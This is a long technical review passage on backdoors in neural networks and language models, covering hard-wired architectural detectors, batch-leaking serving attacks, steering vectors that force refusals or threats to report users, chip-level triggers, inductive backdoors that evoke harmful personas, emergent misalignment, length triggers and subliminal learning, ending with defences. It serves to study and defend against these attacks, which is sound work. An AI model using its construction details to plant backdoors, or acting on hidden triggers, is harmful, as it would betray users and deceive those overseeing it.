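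The backdoor left what the network learned unchanged, but it still fits Mitchell's definition of inductive bias, which concerns the choice between generalizations, not the effect on the weights. In the AlexNet comparison, the networks with and without a backdoor were equally accurate on clean pictures, but only the ordinary network generalized correctly from them to most of the triggered ones. The backdoored architecture prevented this, although nothing in the clean data required it to.

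The neural tangent kernel makes the change explicit. If K(x, x′) measures how much a correction at x′ changes the output at x in the ordinary network, the kernel with the backdoor is

K\*(x, x′) = (1 − d(x))·(1 − d(x′))·K(x, x′)

The value stays the same between two clean pictures but becomes 0 between a triggered picture and any other, so nothing the network learns elsewhere can affect its response to the trigger. On Mitchell's definition, this is purely inductive bias, because every function the architecture can express responds to the trigger in the same way, whatever the training data.

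In *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, Gordon and Desjardins (1995) distinguish representational bias, which determines the set of rules a learner can consider, from procedural bias, which determines the order in which it considers them. They call a representational bias correct if the set includes the true rule. By that definition, a hard-wired backdoor is an incorrect representational bias, though the error doesn't show on clean data.

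More recent definitions describe a preference. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) defines an inductive bias as something that lets a learning algorithm prioritise one solution over another, independently of the data. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) uses similar wording. By these definitions the backdoor is harder to count as a bias, because the learner has no alternative to it. The backdoor resembles a small program that someone has placed beside the learner to override the result.

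The experiments with finished networks support this second reading. Training a network on clean pictures and then adding a perfect backdoor gives exactly the same result as adding the backdoor first and then training. An ordinary inductive bias, such as the weight sharing in a convolutional network, has to be present during training because it affects what the network learns from each example. If someone forced the connections of a network trained without shared weights to share them, its answers to ordinary pictures would change.

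Faint detectors do influence learning. When Langford and colleagues trained networks with them for ten epochs, the weights moved away from those of the ordinary network and settled at different values, with similar accuracy. But this influence is a side effect of imperfect detection. The researchers did not use it to create the response to the trigger, or show that it could do so.

The preference reading has its own difficulty, because many researchers who use it also count hard limits as biases. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* lists convolution as an example, although a convolutional layer treats shifted pictures alike for every setting of its weights. These researchers therefore can't exclude the backdoor on the grounds that it holds for all weights. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) avoids the inconsistency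 by separating a model's support, the range of data sets it can account for, from its inductive biases, the relative probabilities it gives those data sets before training.

In these terms, the backdoor limits the model's support. When the scores are all 0, the network gives each of ten classes a probability of 1/10, whatever its weights. A labelled triggered picture therefore multiplies the likelihood of every setting of the weights by 1/10. It can't make one setting more plausible than another, just as its zero gradient can't change the weights during training.

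### A backdoor without a separate detector

A second construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* doesn't fit the picture of a program beside the learner. It concerns classifiers that first compute many random features of an input,

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

and then train only the weights wᵢ of a sum Σ wᵢ·φᵢ(x), whose sign is the answer. The lists gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ are random and stay fixed. A dishonest supplier chooses a secret pattern ω and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·ω is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding ω to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, apart from whole turns that make no difference, so

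φᵢ(x + ω) ≈ −φᵢ(x)

Every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer, whatever weights wᵢ training produces. The proof assumes that the original sum isn't too close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that nobody can efficiently distinguish the altered, random-looking gᵢ from honest ones, even with full access to the model, if a well-studied problem in cryptography is as hard as researchers believe.

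This backdoor has no separate detector or path, because the classifier learns from the same features that respond to the trigger. Adding ω reverses the answer for all weights, which is a symmetry much like that of a convolutional layer. If convolution counts as an inductive bias, this symmetry probably does too.

The trigger reverses whatever answer training taught the classifier to give, so the response is partly learned. With two classes, the attacker still has control, because knowing the ordinary answer is enough to know the reversed one. The supplier's random numbers belong to the architecture in the sense that training doesn't adjust them, but a user who draws new ones removes the backdoor. The construction also works only for classifiers that train just their last layer, which excludes most modern networks.

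### Claims that depend on the definition

Whether a backdoor survives retraining depends on whether it meets the conditions, not on which definition one adopts. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes architectural backdoors in general as immune to weight resets and fine-tuning. That claim is too broad. It holds for this construction but not for detectors that rely on trained values inside the network.

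Bober-Irizar and colleagues state that such backdoors hide in a network's inductive bias, but whether this is true depends on how inductive bias is defined. Under Mitchell's definition, Langford and colleagues gave the clearest example of it. If inductive bias is read as a preference, Langford and colleagues' perfect backdoors are evidence against the statement, because the backdoors left the learned weights unchanged.

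The choice of definition matters most for the claim that an attacker could design an architecture so that ordinary training produces a chosen response. The hard-wired case shows that inductive bias can carry a backdoor under Mitchell's definition. It does not show that an attacker can steer what a network learns, because that claim concerns a preference among learnable functions. Langford and colleagues note that their architectures are biased in an obvious way. They suggest that others could have less explicit biases, for example towards discriminating by a sensitive attribute, but they did not build one.

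Training can sometimes make a soft preference almost as firm as a built-in rule. Wilson describes networks that favoured treating rotated molecules alike and did so almost perfectly after training on a small amount of data. He also cites a finding that trained vision transformers can follow shift symmetry in images more closely than convolutional networks, which have it built in but follow it only approximately. In the molecule example, however, the training data had the symmetry that the network favoured, so each example strengthened the preference. Clean data contain no triggered examples, so they can't strengthen a preference for the attacker's response in the same way.

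## 2024–2026: architectural backdoors in language models

The image backdoors of 2022 and 2024 mostly read raw pixels, which don't depend on the network's weights. Text suits a fixed detector even better. Before a language model runs, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A detector can check for the trigger's exact numbers, without having to allow for differences in angle or brightness as it would with a photograph.

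The rest of the network differs more from an image classifier. An embedding table turns each token ID into a list of numbers, and a stack of transformer layers revises these lists, using attention to pass information between tokens. A text generator predicts one token, adds it to the text and runs again, so a backdoor has to stay active for hundreds of runs to control a whole answer. Users also rarely train large language models from scratch, so an attacker has less need for a backdoor that survives new weights.

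### Random noise in text classifiers

Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, presented their attack as the first architectural backdoor for language processing. The largest model they tested was BERT, which has about 109 million weights and which they used to sort texts into classes. Their detector compares the input's token numbers with those of the trigger words. A second component adds random noise to the output h of an inner layer:

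h′ = h + ε

The network draws new noise ε from a normal distribution on every run. The standard deviation is close to 1 without the trigger and was 50 with it in the BERT experiments. If a weight matrix W turns h′ = h + ε into class scores, the scores are W·h + W·ε. When the noise is strong enough, W·ε outweighs W·h and the answer is close to random.

The 2022 backdoor added a fixed signal, which trainable weights could learn to subtract, but no weights can subtract noise that changes on every run. Training could still make h so large that the noise hardly matters. However, clean texts receive only the weak noise, so training on them doesn't require such a large h.

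The trigger cut BERT's accuracy at classifying financial news into 20 classes from 86.2% to 9.3%. On film reviews, accuracy fell less, from 90.9% to 60.9%, because there are only two classes and a random answer is right about half the time. The randomness could expose the backdoor, because a user who submits the same triggered text twice may get two different answers.

Fine-tuning on three new data sets barely weakened the backdoor. The attack is "defence-aware" because it evades BDDR, a defence that monitors how the model's output probabilities change when a word is removed. Another defence, ONION, deletes words that look out of place, which can remove the trigger before it reaches the hard-wired detector. ONION raised accuracy on news articles containing the trigger from about 34% to 82%.

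Neither the detector nor the noise depends on trained weights, so the backdoor should survive retraining from scratch. Miah and Bi claim that it does, but they report no test in which they discarded BERT's weights. The closest evidence is from a transformer with about 496,000 weights that they trained from scratch with the backdoor in place. On four data sets, at least 96% of triggered texts produced random answers by their measure. On film reviews, only 57–71% did, depending on where Miah and Bi added the noise.

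The accuracy figures for this small network are less reliable. One of the news data sets had 19,140 validation texts, but nearly all the accuracies reported for it, such as 84.61%, 92.30% and 30.76%, are multiples of one thirteenth. This suggests the researchers calculated them from only 13 texts.

### A scrambled reading order

Deshmukh, Nagaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *BadScan*, attacked state-space models, an alternative to transformers for text, images and sound. These models read a sequence one element at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size. In simplified form,

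u(t) = E·u(t − 1) + F·x(t)

where x(t) is the current element, u(t) is the summary, and E and F contain weights. Starting from zero, the summary after two elements is E·F·x(1) + F·x(2). Swapping the elements gives E·F·x(2) + F·x(1), which is usually different, so the reading order matters.

VMamba, the main model in the study, cuts a picture into patches and reads them in four orders. When the trigger is present, BadScan feeds VMamba randomly chosen patches instead. Some versions also add or multiply pairs of patches, or drop a fifth of them. The detector compares selected bits of the pixel values in two corners of the picture and activates the backdoor if they match. Changing these bits can be invisible. But two pure white corners also match in every bit, so a clean photograph with a plain white border should activate the backdoor too. Deshmukh and colleagues do not report how often this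 happens.

The detector and the replacement reading order are fixed, but the network's final answer still depends on its weights. The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, and it scored 91.1% on clean pictures and 9.3% on triggered ones. A network they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 scored 94% on clean pictures and 15% on triggered ones. By contrast, three backdoors planted through the training data disappeared after retraining from scratch.

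The from-scratch scores are identical to those in the study's main comparison, so both sets probably come from the same network. The ImageNet results are harder to trust because VMamba scored 93% on clean pictures with BadScan but only about 66% in the tests of other attacks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The experiments covered pictures and recordings of kitchen sounds, but no text.

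### Several users in one batch

These two attacks only make a model's answers worse. In a May 2025 paper, later accepted at the IEEE security conference SaTML, Küchler and colleagues changed a language model's architecture to break the separation between simultaneous users.

Running a model on one request at a time leaves much of the processor idle. Servers therefore collect requests from several users into a batch, run the model once on the batch, and return each user's part of the output. The batch is a table with a row for each request. Ordinary layers process each row separately, but any operation that moves numbers between rows lets one user's request affect another's answer.

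Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed in two 2024 papers, the second written with Carlini, that some mixture-of-experts models accidentally leak information between requests. These models send different tokens to different subnetworks, and tokens from the whole batch can compete for places in them. Küchler and colleagues built a deliberate and much more efficient leak that doesn't need such a model.

The attacker changes the computation graph before someone deploys the model, then sends a request containing the trigger. The server software itself works correctly. Let x1 be the attacker's request, x2 another user's request, f(x) the model's normal output and d the detector's result for x1, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The backdoor then makes one of three changes:

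- Read: y1 = (1 − d)·f(x1) + d·f(x2)
- Replace: y2 = (1 − d)·f(x2) + d·f(x1)
- Steer: h2′ = h2 + d·s

Here y1 and y2 are the outputs for the two users, h2 is an internal representation of the second user's request, and s is a stored direction. In the first attack, the attacker receives the other user's answer without that user noticing. In the second, the other user receives the answer to the attacker's request. The third shifts the model's processing so that it writes a different kind of answer.

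The detector must keep d at 1 until the answer is complete. In each attention layer, the model computes a list of numbers called a key for every token. The server caches these keys during generation to avoid recomputing them. Küchler and colleagues placed their detector at the first layer's key cache, where the keys from the start of the prompt remain throughout the answer.

The read and replace attacks together add 19 operations to a model with more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Küchler and colleagues ran no experiments on these attacks and give the success rate as 100% by definition, because copying always works once the detector responds. However, the attacks copy the scores for the next token, not the finished text. If the server picks tokens at random according to these scores, the copied answer could differ in places from the one the victim receives.

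The published example also assumes that the attacker's request comes first in the batch and the victim's second. If a server placed eight requests at random, the attacker's would come first only one time in eight, though a more elaborate detector could check every position. The attacker also doesn't choose who shares the batch. Küchler and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to target a particular person, but an attacker could still eavesdrop on whoever is in the batch. Küchler and colleagues think the main risk comes from third parties who convert models to other formats or redistribute fine-tuned versions.

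### How well steering worked

The read attack reveals the answer a user receives but not the question they asked. Steering can make the model include the question in its answer by repeating it first. Steering alone would only send the question back to the user who wrote it, so the attacker presumably has to combine steering with the read attack.

Küchler and colleagues tested steering on Gemma-2B-IT, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct and Apertus-8B-Instruct. They paired 100 random texts with the outputs they wanted and trained one or two layers on these pairs while freezing the rest of the model. The backdoor stores the resulting weight changes and applies them when the trigger appears. They tried seven choices of layers for each goal and tested each choice on another 100 random texts. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across these choices, with the unaltered model's rate in brackets.

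| Goal | Gemma | Qwen | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question, first wording | 7–88% (8%) | 83–100% (6%) | 86–99% (5%) |
| Repeat the question, second wording | 59–93% (8%) | 86–99% (6%) | 63–95% (5%) |
| Refuse the request | 9–100% (0%) | 40–100% (29%) | 25–100% (11%) |
| Threaten to report the user | 3–99% (2%) | 85–100% (0%) | 34–100% (0%) |

For every goal and model, at least one choice of layers worked in 88% of cases or more. The worst choices had little or no effect on Gemma, but an attacker can try all seven and keep the best.

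The researchers used a keyword to judge success. For example, they counted any answer containing the word "sorry" as a refusal, which may be why the unaltered Qwen model scored 29%. They describe applying the change when the trigger appears in the input, but they don't mention a second user in the batch. The rates therefore measure how strongly the stored change steers a model, not how often one user's trigger steered another user's answer.

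### Would the batch backdoor survive retraining?

Unlike the pixels that the image detectors read, the keys in a language model depend on its weights. Leaving out normalisation and the encoding of token positions, the key for token t in the first layer is

k(t) = W·e(t)

where e(t) is the token's entry in the embedding table and W is a table of weights. Training sets both. The detector adds up all the numbers in the keys of the trigger tokens and checks whether the sum is close to a constant c. The attacker finds c by running the trained model once on the trigger.

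Retraining from scratch would almost certainly stop the backdoor from responding to its trigger, because it replaces W and e(t), which changes the trigger's sum, but leaves c the same. In the published example, c is about 27 and the sum must be within 0.01 of it. If the new sum were equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width 50 that includes this window, the trigger would still work after only one in 2,500 retrainings on average.

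Küchler and colleagues report no experiments after fine-tuning or retraining, so this conclusion is an inference from the design. If it is correct, these attacks are an exception to the claim in the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* that architectural backdoors are immune to weight resets, although the survey includes these attacks among its examples.

Fine-tuning could disable the detector, depending on which weights it changes. The sum depends only on the embedding table and the early part of the first layer, so the detector works exactly as before if the user freezes these and trains the rest. If training changes them, a shift of 0.04% in the sum is enough to disable the detector. Storing the weights with fewer digits, a common way to save memory, might also shift the sum that far.

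Different tokens can produce the same sum, so the detector can respond to more than one phrase despite its narrow window. Küchler and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. Retraining would probably disable the attacker's known trigger, but the copying mechanism would remain in the graph, and any prompt whose keys happened to add up to the old constant would activate it.

This weakness comes from the detector's position in the model, not from language models in general. The read and replace attacks copy outputs regardless of what the weights contain, so only the detector depends on a particular trained model. A detector that read token numbers directly would keep working after retraining as long as the user kept the same tokeniser, because the tokeniser assigns those numbers.

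### A fixed detector with a learned response

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, from July 2026, describes a backdoor in models that process pictures and text together. Its detector compares an input token's number with the trigger's number. The difference is 0 if they match and at least 1 otherwise, so a steep fixed function can turn it into a yes or no. When the trigger is present, the model adds a stored steering vector to an intermediate representation.

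The researchers calculated the vector from two sets of example prompts, one showing the behaviour they wanted and one not:

s = λ·(μA − μB)

Here μA and μB are the model's average internal representations for the two sets, and λ sets the strength. To make a model refuse harmless requests, they used 32 prompts that it already refused and 32 that it answered. They paired every prompt with the same black picture, because a direction calculated from text alone might partly reflect the absence of a picture.

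When the question contained the trigger, Qwen3-VL-8B refused every request in two sets of 20,559 and 5,730 questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 98.7% and 99.8%, respectively. Accuracy on questions without the trigger did not change. The trigger in these tests was an ordinary word that a user might well type when asking about a picture, so a real attacker would need a rarer one to stay hidden. The researchers also applied the method to image generators and to a search system, where it shifted the balance of men and women in the results. They used it on questions about cars as well, to try to make the model name a chosen brand.

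They argue that ordinary fine-tuning can't change the detector because it has no adjustable weights. That argument doesn't cover the response, because they calculated s from one particular set of trained weights. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and may leave the direction's meaning largely intact, but retraining from scratch would not, because the new inner layers can represent refusal along an entirely different direction. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so the old vector would contain almost none of the new refusal direction. The trigger could still disrupt the answer if s is large, but it would no longer reliably cause a refusal.

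The attack targets people who download a trained model and keep its weights, so its threat model excludes retraining from scratch. This is reasonable for large models, whose users can rarely afford to retrain them. However, the near-perfect refusal rates are therefore evidence about the backdoored architecture and weights together, not about how the architecture behaves with new weights.

### When the fixed part is in the chip

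In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) moved the fixed part of a backdoor from the model into the chip that runs it. They consider a dishonest manufacturer of specialised chips for image classifiers, which changes the weights of up to three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when the trigger is present. One small circuit in the chip monitors these neurons, and another raises the score of the attacker's chosen class when their values are high.

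On a normal chip, the altered networks assigned at most 0.6% of triggered pictures to the attacker's class. On the malicious chip, the one-neuron attack succeeded on every triggered picture in all four data sets, and the three-neuron attack succeeded on 93–100%. Clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. The one-neuron attack still succeeded every time after fine-tuning or pruning. Amgain and colleagues explain that the software already classifies triggered pictures correctly, so even fine-tuning on them doesn't train the altered neuron to stop responding.

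Like the batch backdoor, this one combines a detector that depends on trained weights with a fixed response. Retraining from scratch should break the link between them, because the chip would then monitor neurons that no longer signal the trigger. But in one of the two scenarios, the manufacturer alters the neurons after the user has trained a clean model and handed it over, so retraining beforehand would give no protection.

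The published tests cover only image classifiers. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, says he expects the neuron-monitoring method to work for language models too. He says his group is developing such attacks.

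## 2025–2026: triggers that rely on how a model already generalises

Some attackers control part of the training data, or only its order, and rely on the side effects of ordinary training instead of changing the architecture or the chip. In the small model ŷ = w·(x1 + x2), clean training produced a response to the trigger because x2 shared the weight that training had set for x1. A large network reuses its weights across far more inputs. An attacker who can predict some of the side effects can use harmless-looking examples to create a hidden behaviour on other inputs.

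### Clean examples in a chosen order

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, gave an early demonstration. Their attacker controls the software that passes examples to the training program, but every picture and label is genuine. Training usually handles a small batch of examples at a time and moves the weights by their average gradient, so two batches with the same average have the same effect. The attacker works out the gradient g\* that a batch of poisoned pictures would give and looks for a batch B of clean pictures that makes

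‖g(B) − g\*‖

small. Training on B then changes the weights almost as the poisoned batch would have.

This attack would fail in the two-weight model, where no clean example gives a gradient for w2. It can work in a real network because the outputs for clean and triggered pictures depend on many of the same weights.

Shumailov and colleagues tested triggers of this kind on a VGG-16 image classifier with CIFAR-10 images. When the attacker had access to the model, a flag-like trigger covering the whole picture made the network give the attacker's label to 91% of triggered pictures, compared with over 99% after ordinary data poisoning and about 10% without an attack. The success rate varied widely with the target class (a standard deviation of 13 points). Without access to the model, the best average was 68%. A second trigger, made of nine white lines, reached 34% with access and 18% without.

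The backdoor version of the attack may repeat some pictures and omit others, so it selects examples as well as ordering them. Neither the data set nor the architecture contains the backdoor. Retraining from scratch with truly random batches should therefore remove the backdoor.

### Neither trigger nor behaviour in the data

BadNets puts the trigger and the wrong answer together in the training data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, introduced a backdoor whose training data contain neither. They fine-tuned language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on individually harmless examples.

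In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples expressed the goals of the robot that protects people in the film *Terminator 2*. In the first film, set in 1984, the robot is a killer. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the fine-tuned model stated the killer's goals, the opposite of those in its training examples. The connection between the year and the killer came from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large collection of text.

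A simplified formula separates the two contributions. Let c stand for a character whose answers the model can imitate. Then

P(answer | 1984) = Σ P(c)·P(answer | c, 1984)

where the sum runs over all characters. Fine-tuning on examples from other years raises P(c) for one of them. What that character says in 1984 is the second factor, which pretraining has already set. A model doesn't store such a table, but the formula shows how training on good behaviour can make bad behaviour more likely under a condition that the training data never mention.

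Harmless facts can also add up to a harmful persona. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler but don't individually identify him, such as a taste for Wagner. The model then answered as Hitler and gave harmful answers on other subjects. Suppose the odds of this character start at one in a million, and each detail is only 1.2 times as likely under it as under the alternatives. If the details are independent evidence, 90 of them multiply the odds by 1.2⁹⁰, or about 13 million, which raises the odds to about 13 to 1 in favour of the character. Gradient descent doesn't follow this rule exactly, but a filter that inspects one example at a time would still find only weak evidence in each.

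Another experiment tested directly whether the model had done more than memorise. Betley and colleagues trained it to answer as various American presidents when the prompt contained a code that concealed the president's number in the historical sequence. They left two presidents and their codes out of training. In some runs the model still responded to the missing codes as the right presidents, which it could not have done by memorising pairs. In other runs it learned the training pairs but failed on the new codes. The runs differed only in their random seed, so an attacker could not count on the result.

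Other groups have reproduced effects of this kind. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, to answer numbers with city names such as "Danzig". The data contained no nationalist text, yet the model began to express German nationalism unprompted. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) examined an inductive backdoor in which a date in the prompt made the model favour Israel when answering questions unrelated to its training task. Internal features shared by several ordinary backdoors did not respond strongly to this one. The researchers interpret those features as a general switch between modes of behaviour, and the inductive backdoor as a bias tied to particular concepts. If they are right, the two kinds of backdoor differ inside the network as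 well as in their training data.

### How far a trigger spreads

A trigger can also generalise when the behaviour is in the training data. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), a model learned to insert security flaws into code when the context suggested it was working alongside other AI agents. The researchers withheld five types of clue from training. A model trained on a broad range of other clues responded to the withheld types in 97.6% of cases by one automatic check and 66% by another, compared with 18.5% for a model trained on a narrow range. The result held on a second base model and with a new random seed. The broad training set was also larger, so the difference could be at least partly due to the amount of data rather than its variety.

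Attackers can also overestimate how far a trigger will generalise. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), researchers planted a trigger that cited a numbered section of a technical standard. They expected the model to learn the general pattern because it seemed simpler than the exact phrase, but tests with 42 phrases pointed to a narrower rule. An attacker therefore can't use a broad preference for simple functions to predict which rule a model will learn, since the rule a person finds simplest may not be the easiest for the network to learn. *Lilith* (2026) found that planting one trigger could make a family of unseen triggers work, depending mainly on how closely the network's internal representations of the triggers aligned.

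Some triggers arise without an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example gives harmful answers on many subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but when the researchers moved three of the questions to a maritime or seafood setting, 1.4% to 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

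The effect was larger when the training data mixed insecure computer code with ordinary conversations. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code. Without this cue, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, respectively, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Nobody had chosen the cue as a trigger, but it worked as one because it resembled the context of the bad examples.

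Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which the training data includes an instruction that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. This suppressed the behaviour on ordinary prompts, but the instruction became a trigger for it. Harmless instructions of a similar form also became triggers, even some with the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports an independent search that also found such surprising triggers in some setups.

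### A trigger made of length

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of tokens in the input as the trigger. The attacker adds poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data, as in BadNets, but the examples contain no special word or phrase. The attack relies on information that a transformer computes for another purpose.

Attention compares tokens with one another, and the comparison alone takes no account of word order. Transformers therefore add information about position. Many current models do this by rotating the two lists of numbers they compare, the query q of one token and the key k of another, by angles that grow with each token's position. For tokens at positions m and n, the result has the form

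score = q·R(n − m)·k

where R(n − m) is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens. An input of T tokens contains distances up to T − 1, so a long text exposes the network to distances that a short one does not.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the backdoor uses these distances. They trained Gemma-3-4B to sort news into four topics and to give one chosen topic whenever the input had at least 90 tokens. They then took texts of 30 to 60 tokens and altered only the position numbers:

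| Change to the position numbers | Share given the chosen topic |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| 40 or 80 added to every position | 24.2% |
| Every position doubled | 81.7% |
| Every position tripled | 100% |

Adding a constant to the token positions leaves the distances between them unchanged, and the topic appeared at its natural frequency. Tripling the positions gives even a 31-token text a maximum distance of 90, and the backdoor activated every time. Adding 50 dummy tokens that the attention layers ignored had no effect.

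This experiment also rules out the simpler explanation that the backdoor measures length without using position numbers. In a text generator, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a layer that averages over all of them gives the first of n tokens a weight of 1/n. The network could in principle work out length from that weight. But stretching the position numbers doesn't change n, so a backdoor that relied only on this weight would not have responded.

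The architecture supplies information about input length, but training determines whether that information affects the answer. Wen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using the values inside each layer. The classifier's score, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing, fell to 0.90 by layer 34 in a clean model but stayed at 1 through the last layer in the backdoored model.

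With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded on 91.4% of long inputs on average, with a spread of 8.5 points. A clean model would give the chosen topic about 25% of the time. With more poisoned examples, success was close to 100% in four model families and four sizes of Gemma-3, from 270 million to 12 billion weights. The network learned a gradual boundary. In a version meant to reveal the model's hidden instructions at 64 tokens or more, success was already 15% at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67.

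A conversation can also become long enough to trigger the backdoor without anyone intending it. In one test, the backdoor was meant to produce an email command containing the conversation history. It did so correctly in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and in 75% of those with at least 700, though the longer group had only 32 conversations.

To test persistence, Wen and colleagues took a model backdoored to reveal its hidden instructions and fine-tuned it on the news task. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%, while accuracy on the news task was normal, at 91.6%. This was a single test with one unrelated task, and it didn't cover retraining from scratch. A model retrained that way would still receive position information, but without the poisoned examples, nothing would train it to connect length with the attacker's behaviour.

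### When a trait depends on shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described another side effect of training, called subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, only on those numbers, and it sometimes acquired the same preference. The preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, but Cloud and colleagues did not find this effect between models with independent starting weights.

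A calculation for one small training step shows why a shared start matters. Let both models start at weights θ, and let the teacher's training move it to θ + εΔ, where Δ is a direction and ε is small. On any input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about ε·(∇f(x)·Δ). If the student takes a step of size η to imitate this output under the squared loss, its weights change by

η·ε·(∇f(x)·Δ)·∇f(x)

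The component of this change along Δ is proportional to η·ε·(∇f(x)·Δ)², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even one unrelated to animals, therefore either moves the student in the teacher's direction or doesn't move it along Δ at all. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, most of the difference between their outputs comes from those starting weights, and this guarantee no longer holds.

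However, a trait can also pass without the guarantee. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the initial random weights, the order of the pretraining data and the model itself. The first column below gives the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The second gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal among those successful students.

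| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the weakest of these effects occurred too often to be chance, so transfer does not require shared starting weights. Sharing them made transfer much stronger in Pythia, but in the OLMo family, models that shared only their initial weights did slightly worse than models that shared only their pretraining text. When students learned from the teacher's full list of token probabilities, identical models had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues note that their strongest results between different Pythia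 models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

The training method may matter too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only when fine-tuning trained a small add-on to frozen weights, not when it changed all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. The number lists are an unreliable channel for an attacker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer between models to model-specific components of the signal.

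### Architecture, pretraining or data

Pretraining is the most plausible source of the inductive backdoors. A transformer with random weights has no link between 1984 and a fictional killer, and the fine-tuning examples don't provide one. Experiments on emergent misalignment, a related case, also support this explanation. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining, with the same architecture and the same fine-tuning on insecure code. Some versions became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction reversed repeatedly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal values before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would later answer badly, though they present this as a tentative signal.

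The fine-tuning data determine which of the model's existing associations become active. Changing the share of bad examples or the variety of clues altered the results in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues and in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*. In MetaBackdoor, the model learns the link between trigger and behaviour entirely from the fine-tuning data, and the architecture provides only the signal that the trigger uses.

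Comparing finished models reveals little about the effect of architecture, because they also differ in pretraining. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) gave 12 open models from four families the same kind of narrow training. Only two consistently showed emergent misalignment, and larger models were more susceptible. Either architecture or pretraining could explain the differences between families. MetaBackdoor had similar success rates across four families, so the attack is not peculiar to one model. But all four are transformers, so the results don't show how a different way of handling position would affect the attack.

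The Pythia models allow a more controlled comparison, because they were trained on the same text but differ in depth and width. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities, the 160-million-weight model passed its preference for an animal to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little of theirs. Size may therefore affect how easily a model picks up a trait. But the models also differ in their starting weights, and the experiment tested a general preference rather than a response to a trigger.

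Researchers could directly test whether an architecture makes a language model more prone to inductive backdoors or length triggers by pretraining a transformer and a different kind of network on the same text in the same order, with several random starts for each. They would then fine-tune all of the networks on the same examples. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. Teney and colleagues did change the architecture while holding the data fixed, and found that a single constant altered which feature their networks learned, but those networks were small and the feature was in the training data.

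## What detection and removal can and cannot do

A hard-wired backdoor works only if its trigger detector reads values that the attacker can interpret in advance, the trigger reaches the detector intact, the detector's signal reaches the output, and the user runs the architecture as supplied. A defence works if it breaks any one of these conditions. Most older defences break none of them, because researchers designed them for backdoors in the weights.

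### Why the usual tools miss fixed detectors

Fine-tuning changes only weights, so it can't alter a trigger detector that has no weights. Fine-Pruning, which removes rarely active neurons, also leaves such a detector in place because the detector isn't among the neurons it ranks.

A broader version of pruning might work. A defender could record every intermediate value in the computation graph on clean inputs and look for branches whose output never changes. If the backdoor's trigger detector is perfect, it always outputs 0 on clean inputs, so replacing it with the constant 0 would remove the backdoor without changing any clean prediction. An attacker could respond by using a slightly imperfect detector, whose output varies a little on clean inputs.

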